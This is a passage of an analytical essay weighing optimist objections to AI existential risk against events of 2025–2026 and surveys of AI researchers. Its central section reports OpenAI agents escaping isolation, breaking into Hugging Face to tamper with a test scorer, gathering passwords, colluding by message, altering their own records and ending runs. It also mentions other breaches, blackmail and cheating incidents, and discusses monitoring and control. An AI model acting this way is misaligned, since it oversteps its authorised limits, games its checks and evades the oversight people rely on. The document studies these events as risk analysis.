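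The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to overcome most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In its reply, the group calls this the key disagreement.

One of those limits is that learning in the real world is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety restricted how quickly developers could expand each round of testing. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that it sees no reason why AI should always need more data than people do. A reader replied that teenagers may not be learning from scratch, since evolution may have given them skills such as balance that they only have to apply to driving. If so, how fast teenagers learn to drive is weak evidence of how fast a machine could.

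The two sides also dispute how fast people are adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that courts and hospitals mostly still use decades-old statistical methods for important predictions. The AI Futures Project replied that the boldest users set the pace, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answered with an American Medical Association survey. It found that most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The survey is a good reason to doubt that medicine is changing quickly. But the project's scenario depends mainly on quick adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and Narayanan and Kapoor had left military AI out of their essay.

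On control, the AI Futures Project compares ordinary security to choosing a good password, which protects you from criminals but not from Mossad. Intelligence agencies also have to worry that their own staff are secretly working for the enemy, which is roughly the alignment problem. The group concedes that control is important while AI is close to human level, and that it might work indefinitely if AI stayed as weak as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

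Narayanan and Kapoor also class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, one that may turn out to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast it with nuclear war, whose probability no measurement could settle. The AI Futures Project replied that nuclear forecasts also depend on unknown facts, and that on the prediction site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%. It added that many people dismissed COVID-19 as speculative in early 2020. These are good criticisms of the distinction, especially since Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the equally uncertain worry that AI will erode social trust. But the group admits that Narayanan and Kapoor don't explicitly tell policymakers in the essay to neglect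 speculative risks.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, by then renamed AI as Normal Technology. They declined to answer point by point because they felt the reply, which they attribute to Scott Alexander, author of the 2016 FAQ, "mostly talks past us". They had barely discussed self-improvement because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI are outside the system, in regulation, organisations and the need for real-world data, so a better technical design can't remove them.

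They also thought Alexander had misunderstood their prediction that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their interests. He argued that evolution had no reason to give humans the best possible forecasting ability. They replied that human ability includes our tools, so better AI will often improve the human team too. This reply clears up the misunderstanding but makes the prediction harder to test, since someone has to decide how much AI the human team may use.

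Their most important concession is in a footnote, where they write that their whole thesis might be wrong and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved". Elsewhere in the same piece, they say that their framework holds even if AI improves itself. The two positions are consistent, but the footnote implies that RSI is the development that should most shake their confidence.

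### What the two sides signed

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk in November, sets out eleven points of agreement. The other signatories were Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote AI 2027. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft. The article grew out of a two-day workshop in July, where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

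The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, equally well but faster and more cheaply.

| Both sides signed | Still in dispute |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI | Whether it stops being normal somewhat earlier, as AGI gets close |
| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether it could come out of a laboratory, or would need slow learning in the real world |
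| AI will probably match experts on most existing benchmarks soon | How much that reveals about real jobs |
| In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived before then | Whether developers will fix such failures within about ten years or take much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | How much more it could matter |
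| Alignment is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it as the last line of defence | Whether other controls will still work on superhuman AI |
| Today's AI must not run critical systems on its own | Whether people could safely hand over such powers later |
| Transparency, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers are beneficial | No disagreement stated |
| Governments need the expertise to track AI | No disagreement stated |
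| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | No disagreement stated |
| A secret, rapid increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would cause an explosion or run into bottlenecks |

The agreement on alignment is the most useful one for comparing optimists with pessimists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They therefore reject Andreessen's view that there is nothing to align. Their optimism depends on people keeping power away from such systems, which the scenario predicts will fail once the systems become clever enough.

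Both sides made some concessions. Between the scenario's publication and November, Kokotajlo moved his median date for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen from 2031 to 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful".

That gives their view a test with a deadline, though they have also argued that we may not know whether somebody has built AGI even after it happens. They wrote in September that a new breakthrough shouldn't make readers more sceptical of them, because their prediction of slow effects is compatible with fast progress in the laboratory. Impressive benchmark scores therefore can't refute their view. Rapid adoption in high-risk work, or AI research that speeds up sharply without human help, would be much better evidence against it. The dispute depends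 on whether faster progress inside a laboratory can overcome the obstacles outside it.

### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that can explain any observation after the fact. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by mentioning critics who think it will destroy the world. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want the theory to make testable predictions about earlier systems. They complain that the misalignment chapter in Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers a conversation between two aliens and stories about an imaginary company, but almost no experiments.

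When people cite reassuring behaviour by chatbots, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot repeatedly trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its real motives. Barnett and colleagues think you could say the same about anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The comparison makes a fair point about suspicion without evidence, but we know from long experience that poisoners are rare, whereas the dispute about AI is over how common bad motives would be.

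They also say that the analogy with evolution fails, for much the same reason as Belrose and Pope, and that gradient descent is closer to how a person learns from their culture. For example, someone who grows up where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a paragraph-by-paragraph answer on LessWrong, objects that cultures have far less success in teaching people to avoid extramarital sex. Both examples are plausible, and together they suggest that training on a value works better when nothing else opposes it.

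Yudkowsky and Soares have published an online list of incidents, including blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks, as evidence that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things, so the incidents fit human drives better. S.K. replies that no ordinary human shares GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, and also points out that human drives would be little comfort, since people have committed genocide. S.K.'s second point matters more, because a system with an ordinary human appetite for power could be very dangerous if it were far cleverer than everyone else and could copy itself.

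The main disagreement is whether developers will get more than one try. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every safety method must be in place before an AI becomes able to kill us, and must then work on the first attempt. Soares made the same point to Belrose and Pope in 2023 in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, warning that if you get it wrong, you die and can't retrain the system and try again.

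Barnett and colleagues doubt there is a sharp line between "before" and "after". They say that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and fix problems. They add that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, found faults and patched them.

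Even if AI capabilities increase gradually, some system will be the first that could win against humans, and the lessons from weaker systems have to apply to it. But the middle stage might provide warnings. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has a reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success, so some attempts would probably fail in public. How much those failures help depends on whether developers fix the underlying cause or only train away the behaviour they caught.

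### What would count as a test

Barnett and colleagues say that the theory most naturally predicts AIs plotting to kill everyone, but that we rarely if ever catch one doing so, even though millions of people use AI every day in unfamiliar situations. Frequent plots would presumably change their minds. S.K. answers that no existing AI could survive without people or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying, and that the best models probably know when someone is testing them. Both of S.K.'s points are reasonable, but they mean that very little today's systems could do would count against the theory.

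Defenders of the theory can't use that answer and also treat the incidents as strong support. Suppose a year of testing has a 60% chance of exposing serious misbehaviour if the theory is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Finding some should double your odds on the theory, and finding none should multiply them by 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. If a clever AI would instead hide its drives so well that the chances are 10% and 9%, neither a clean year nor an incident should change your odds much.

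The optimists' theory that AIs have human drives is also hard to test. People blackmail, cheat, flatter and murder, so almost any misbehaviour fits it. Their claim about gradual improvement is easier to test, because it implies that problems stay solved and that each generation is at least as controllable as the one before. If more capable models became harder to control despite years of patching, that would count against Barnett and colleagues.

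Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an AI's eventual preferences are practically impossible to predict. Developers could test this by publishing predictions of what a new model will do in situations very unlike its training, which outsiders could then check. Repeated success would weaken the claim, though it wouldn't show what the model would do if it could really take power.

No test of weaker systems can directly settle that last question, which is a problem for both sides. People who expect disaster and people who expect superintelligence to go well may predict much the same events until it arrives. The charge of unfalsifiability therefore leads back to the burden of proof. Barnett and colleagues could say that it falls on whoever predicts something unprecedented, while Bengio would say that it falls on whoever wants to build superintelligence.

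### Exchanges in 2026

The argument continued on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a member reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on 27 January 2026. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had years earlier anticipated this insistence on a single kind of evidence.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (RAND, March 2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs arrangements that let people live alongside it while keeping meaningful control of their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build those arrangements. An optimist and a pessimist could accept both needs without agreeing on p(doom), much as the signatories of the joint statement could agree on audits.

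## What the events of 2025 and 2026 showed about the objections

By December 2026, there was evidence on three predictions that follow from optimist objections. If AGI is many decades away, AI should be improving slowly or running into obvious limits. If AI only does what its owners tell it, it shouldn't break into places where nobody sent it. If companies build only safe systems, they should find the dangerous faults before outsiders do.

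### Is AGI many decades away?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the most widely cited measure of AI progress. It gives AI agents software tasks that it has also timed human experts doing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January 2026, putting the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It later cut recent figures by up to 20%. In the spring it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, the most its tasks could reliably measure, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

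Two re-analyses test how reliable these numbers are. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early progress look less impressive, but not the progress since 2025, when the best horizons were already longer than 30 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. It found that a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

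The doubling time, recently about four months, affects a forecast far more than errors in the measured horizons do. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 16 hours, so at that rate agents would reach a horizon of that length in mid-2028. If METR's horizons were 2.3 times too long, that date would be only about five months later.

The best objection is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks inside those companies than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. If horizons on real work are a hundred times shorter but still double every four months, agents reach the working-year horizon only a little over two years later. If those shorter horizons double once a year, agents don't reach it until about 2040. The sceptic's case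 therefore depends mostly on slower growth in real work, and Naam's evidence for that covers only a few months at OpenAI. He also notes that Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some abilities was still exponential, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can automatically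 check whether a research idea is good. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that success on benchmarks is weak evidence of performance in real jobs.

Expert forecasts still differ widely. In spring 2026, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. In late 2025, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a twenty-year gap. "Many decades" is still a respectable forecast, but events have made it much harder to be certain of it.

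One of Bengio's own concessions was that AI had real gaps in reasoning and planning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The best model scored 0.5% on it in March 2026. Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that carried its reasoning over from step to step. On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person. These puzzles are much simpler than planning a research project, but an optimist could no longer quote Bengio's concession as a description of the best systems.

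### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Bengio's argument that AGI could quickly lead to ASI depends on an AI as good as the best researchers. Nobody has such an AI, but METR investigated whether weaker systems already speed up research. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance.

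The size of the speed-up depends on the measure:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times the earlier pace, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same analysis with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
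| How much more productive staff think AI makes them | About 12 times, among users of the best internal model |

The last figure comes from informal polls and interviews, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains. Compared with the others, it suggests a bottleneck. In the formula from the discussion of Bengio's essay, speed = Lᵃ × K¹⁻ᵃ, where L is research labour and K is computing power for experiments. If staff did twelve times as much work and progress doubled, *a* is about 0.28, and a hundredfold increase in labour alone would make progress less than four times as fast. That would be evidence against ASI arriving within months of AGI. But people may exaggerate how much a tool helps them. If the true gain was threefold, *a* is about 0.63, and the same increase in labour would make progress about eighteen times as fast.

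METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view changed several times as it received more data. Some people who were already worried were surprised. According to the blogger Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would show competitors how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but sceptics still have to trust METR's judgement. The evidence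 makes a feedback loop more plausible than it was in 2024, but because people still direct the research, it doesn't show how strong a loop would become without them.

### Do systems do what they are told?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they evaded both restrictions, entered parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

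Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those 700 were a small percentage of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, though many of the others may never have come across the messages.

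This is strong evidence against Andreessen's argument that AI is safe because people build, own and control it. OpenAI built, owned and ran every one of these agents. It also tests several of the written replies' more specific claims:

- **Tampering with the score.** This is the worst loophole that Bengio describes. The agents' main reason for attacking Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They never gained control of it.
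- **Instrumental goals.** OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access, information and passwords that might be useful to the group. This is the kind of resource-gathering that the misalignment argument predicts.
- **Knowing and caring.** Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it. One reasoned, "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." Alexander's FAQ claims that an AI can know what people want without acting on it, and that is roughly what happened.
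- **Staying switched on.** Here the argument did less well. According to Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest.
- **Deceiving people.** Agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer.

The days of hacking also gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but believed the scorer would reject it because they had cheated to get it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this. The episode is some evidence against the objection that a very capable machine would be too clever to pursue a stupid goal, though these agents misjudged the scorer rather than the value of their goal.

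OpenAI also found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training reinforced the probing. OpenAI thinks this may have made the later behaviour more likely. So gradient descent, which Belrose and Pope expected to remove secret plans, strengthened a habit that earned a reward, as it did with the parcel robot.

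The three independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their investigation. To read about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI tools that they considered often unreliable. They didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or confirm its description of the training, so readers have only the company's account of both. But a company has little reason to exaggerate such a failure.

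OpenAI was not the only company affected. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. These cases vary widely in severity, and none came close to an existential catastrophe.

### Did the safeguards fail?

Optimists can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later measured the same kind of behaviour with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT product, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been on during these tests. The agents'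 behaviour had a fairly specific cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An agent that was free to report that a task couldn't be done would have had much less reason to cheat.

These results support Belrose and Pope's view that developers have powerful ways of controlling AI, but they also support Byrnes's reply that a solution doesn't help if people don't use it. An internal OpenAI team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The managers who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't understand the significance of those messages and that access, and OpenAI identified the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warnings that the company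 missed or didn't act on.

The incidents gave mixed support to the checkpoints argument, that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. People had many chances and missed most of them, but they still stopped the agents before anyone was seriously hurt. Alexander had feared that a power-seeking AI would behave well in testing until it was strong enough to win. These agents misbehaved while people could still stop them, which fits Barnett and colleagues' prediction that faults will appear during a middle stage when developers can fix them. However, an AI that successfully hid its intentions wouldn't appear in the record, so the incidents can't show how common such deception is.

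Barnett and colleagues' prediction also implies that once developers fix a problem, it stays fixed. OpenAI built a test based on the July incident. The test gives a model a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI. That is an impressive improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about.

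In September another OpenAI research model reached the internet during training when it was supposed to be offline. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security improvements made after July had proved insufficient. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. So a fix that seemed complete in one model didn't carry over to its successor. But detection seems to have improved faster than prevention, since OpenAI said its new monitoring had caught the September incident, and it found the fault in GPT-6.1 before releasing it to the public.

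### Will companies build only safe systems?

Bengio's doubts about companies gained some support in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. This is almost exactly the racing problem Bengio described, at a company that advertises its concern for safety.

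But both Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some of their work later in the year. Anthropic halted outside testing of its models' hacking abilities and stopped some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of the training of models it meant to release and delayed its largest planned training run. It stopped training its latest models again in late September, hours after disclosing that agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. The company said it expects to "hit pause" again (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). No law required these pauses, and OpenAI says its first pause cost it a great deal.

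The pauses were also short, and each followed an incident. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that training resumed on 1 October with the models kept offline. That was less than a week after the second pause began. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, in a period when METR found his company moving at twice its old speed. The two aren't strictly inconsistent, since a company may want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. For the objection, these events show that companies do respond to danger, but they haven't built only well-behaved systems, and competition still affects how long they are willing to stop.

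The other half of this objection is that existing laws are enough. California began testing that on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his claim that they showed a "loss of control". According to Inc. Russia, he is relying on the state's unfair competition law and alleges that the public had never heard of most of the incidents. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says that every large developer faces the same risks. In the week of the lawsuit, it agreed to let four outside organisations examine its systems.

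If the court orders changes to how OpenAI tests its models, optimists will be able to say that an ordinary law dealt with a new danger. But legal action came four months after the attack on Hugging Face. That delay is tolerable after a data breach, but a lawsuit is no help after a disaster that leaves no one to bring it.

### Results that favour the optimists

Experiments have so far given little support to fears of misuse. The best direct test, a randomised trial of novices attempting laboratory work in biology, found no significant benefit from access to AI models of mid-2025. This is better evidence than a chatbot's score on a biology exam, because a person who knows the right answer may still spoil the experiment. The result counts against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 could turn an amateur into a bioweapons maker.

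The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about how much the same help would benefit trained scientists. A modest effect can also fail to reach statistical significance if few participants succeed in either group. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% with it. In a trial with 75 people in each group, that means about four successes against seven or eight, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Doubling the number of capable attackers would matter a great deal, but the trial would have to be several times larger to detect it reliably.

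On jobs, Andreessen has been mostly right so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that they had found no widespread displacement of American workers. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, so AI has had some effect. Job losses have little bearing on extinction, but the evidence on them favours Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption will be slow.

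AI companies have also generally rated the risk from misalignment in their own current models as low. These ratings are weak evidence by themselves because the companies are assessing themselves, and OpenAI wrote after July that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Both judgements can be true, since an agent may break into another company's servers but be far from able to keep control of anything once people respond.

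The most interesting result for the optimists came from an experiment in which automated AI researchers mitigated all ten alignment failures they were given. Belrose and Pope's case for a 1% risk relies on each generation of AI helping to control the next, and this is an early sign that it could. Greenblatt's objection still applies, because people already knew what the ten failures were and could check whether the fixes worked. In the Hugging Face case, the hard part was noticing that something had gone wrong. METR found that models can't yet design a useful test for AI, which suggests that they would help least with noticing such problems.

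### Objections that no event has tested

No one has built an ASI, so the events of 2025 and 2026 don't show whether one would be kind to us. Some of the agents in the July incident refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and a few tried to stop the others from transferring private data. An optimist could take this as a sign that AI absorbs some human decency from its training, though a pessimist could reply that the attack went ahead anyway.

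That reply is also relevant to the argument that open-source AI would keep rogue systems in check. But the agents that objected weren't defending anything, and no one had given them the means to. A fair test would need good systems assigned to protect Hugging Face, with computing power similar to the attackers'. Bengio conceded that open release currently does more good than harm, but that may change soon, since OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities behind the July attack before long.

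The objections that slowing down would do harm are untested because nobody has slowed down for long. A pause of a few days or weeks at one company delays no identifiable cancer drug, and it doesn't show what a pause of several years would do to medicine or the balance of power. Nobody has tested a treaty either. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Exchanging warnings requires much less trust than accepting limits, and it doesn't raise the verification problem that Bengio considers the main obstacle.

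The claim that we will get only one try also remains open. After every failure so far, people have been able to investigate it, repair the damage and argue about the cause. Barnett and colleagues can fairly count each recovery as support for gradual improvement, but Yudkowsky and Soares expected people to recover from the failures of systems too weak to defeat humanity.

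## What sceptical AI researchers believe and which texts they rate highly

Most AI researchers have never published an opinion on existential risk, so people writing replies usually have to guess their objections. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, and Severin Field, who was on an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, asked researchers directly. Gates held long conversations with researchers in 2022, then tried out introductory texts on a smaller group. Field later turned objections from the conversations into a questionnaire.

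### What researchers objected to in conversation

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all of them had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* explains that Gates found them by cold email and paid them. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, which made it less likely that only people worried about it would accept. But Gates says that very few people replied, and that this biased the sample towards friendly people.

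Gates asked when AI might be able to do any human job, such as a chief executive's. He then presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. These are roughly the steps about misalignment and instrumental goals in the standard case for worry.

For each argument, 55 of the 97 people said at some point in the conversation that it was valid. That count is generous because it includes people who also called the argument invalid, as 18 of the 55 did for the argument about designers' intentions. Thirty people said at some point that such AI would never arrive, but nine of them also gave an estimate of when it would.

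Gates and a colleague, Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang, sorted the reasons people gave for rejecting the arguments. The most common were these:

- Engineers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of developing AI.
- Tests will catch faults before anyone releases the system.
- Nobody will give an AI an objective that produces such behaviour.
- People, or other AI systems, will supervise it.
- Human beings aren't aligned with one another either, which suggests a limit to how bad the problem can be.
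- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

Another 17 people thought misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 thought AI less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

Most of these are practical objections from people who build things and expect to fix them, unlike Andreessen's claim that AI can't have goals because it isn't alive. The list is only a rough guide to how common each objection was, because one person did most of the sorting and nobody checked all of it. Gates also skipped some questions when a participant seemed likely to find them frustrating.

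### What "a lasting effect" can mean

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the participants to ask about the interview's effects. Of the 82 who answered, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new action at work.

The question didn't ask which way people's beliefs had moved, or how far, so the result doesn't show that Gates persuaded half of them. Some of the 59% who had never heard of AI alignment may have said yes only because they now knew the subject existed. Other people may have become more confident that the worry was wrong. Among people who had accepted the alignment argument in the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, against about 60% of the rest. Perhaps some who first rejected the argument later came to find it more convincing, but the answers can't show that.

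A demand effect is also an obvious risk, because participants were replying to the person who had interviewed and paid them, and who plainly cared about the subject. In Gates (2023), *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, the best predictor of a lasting effect was whether people had said during the interview that they had changed their minds. That is some evidence that they meant it, but politeness could explain both answers. Gates also had no comparison group of similar researchers who weren't interviewed, and AI kept improving during those months, which could have changed people's views.

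The 15% figure is more informative because doing something at work takes more effort than saying yes. But none of those 12 people had expressed interest in alignment research to Gates during the interview, and "new action" could mean anything from reading a paper to starting a project. The answers suggest only that many researchers found the conversation memorable and a few acted on it. Asking the researchers the two original questions again would have been a better test of persuasion.

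Gates also found that neither a researcher's expected date for AGI nor their agreement with the arguments predicted whether they would be affected. People who had already heard of AI safety and people at higher-ranked universities were slightly more likely to accept the arguments. The link with university rank is some evidence against the idea that only weak researchers worry about AI safety. But Gates examined dozens of relationships without correcting for their number, so a few would look significant by chance.

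In a conversation, unlike in an FAQ, the interviewer can respond to the particular person's objections. Gates's team tried to keep some of this advantage in writing by publishing 83 of the transcripts on the *AI Risk Discussions* website, with an interactive walkthrough of the researchers' views and the arguments about them. Taking objections from interviews seems better than guessing what a reader might object to.

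### Tools, agents and unfamiliar words

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used a language model to pick out the main objections in 42 of the interview transcripts, then reworded them as nine statements. Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of them authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded.

These researchers were less dismissive than the word "sceptic" suggests. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have thought that the risks were overstated but still deserved concern. A reply that assumes sceptics are unconcerned would be wrong about most of this group.

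Field describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that the risks are overstated, and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The division also appears in when people want AGI. About half the sample wanted it soon or as fast as possible, and the other half wanted it later or never.

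The two outlooks are loose groupings. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that strength one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. When experts rated the statement that future AIs will be tools without their own goals on a five-point scale, the average answer was almost exactly neutral and the standard deviation was 1.07. Two fiercely opposed camps would have produced a standard deviation close to 2, so most experts held mild opinions or none.

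Field claims that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. About 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to the same instrumental goals, or had heard only the phrase. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well, which the paper's abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such terms.

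The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. This link is weak, and it doesn't show that reading the literature would change anyone's mind. People already worried about AI have more reason to read it, so the worry may come first.

Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn an AI off, against 41% of the others. The safety researchers in the sample probably explain part of this gap. Field recruited most of them from the fellowship that supported the study, so naturally they knew safety terms and took the risk seriously. But only about 20 to 25 people knew the term well, so the 15% is three or four of them. If there were 20, and seven were safety researchers who all disagreed,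 then three of the other 13 agreed, or 23%, and two more agreeing would have brought that share close to 41%.

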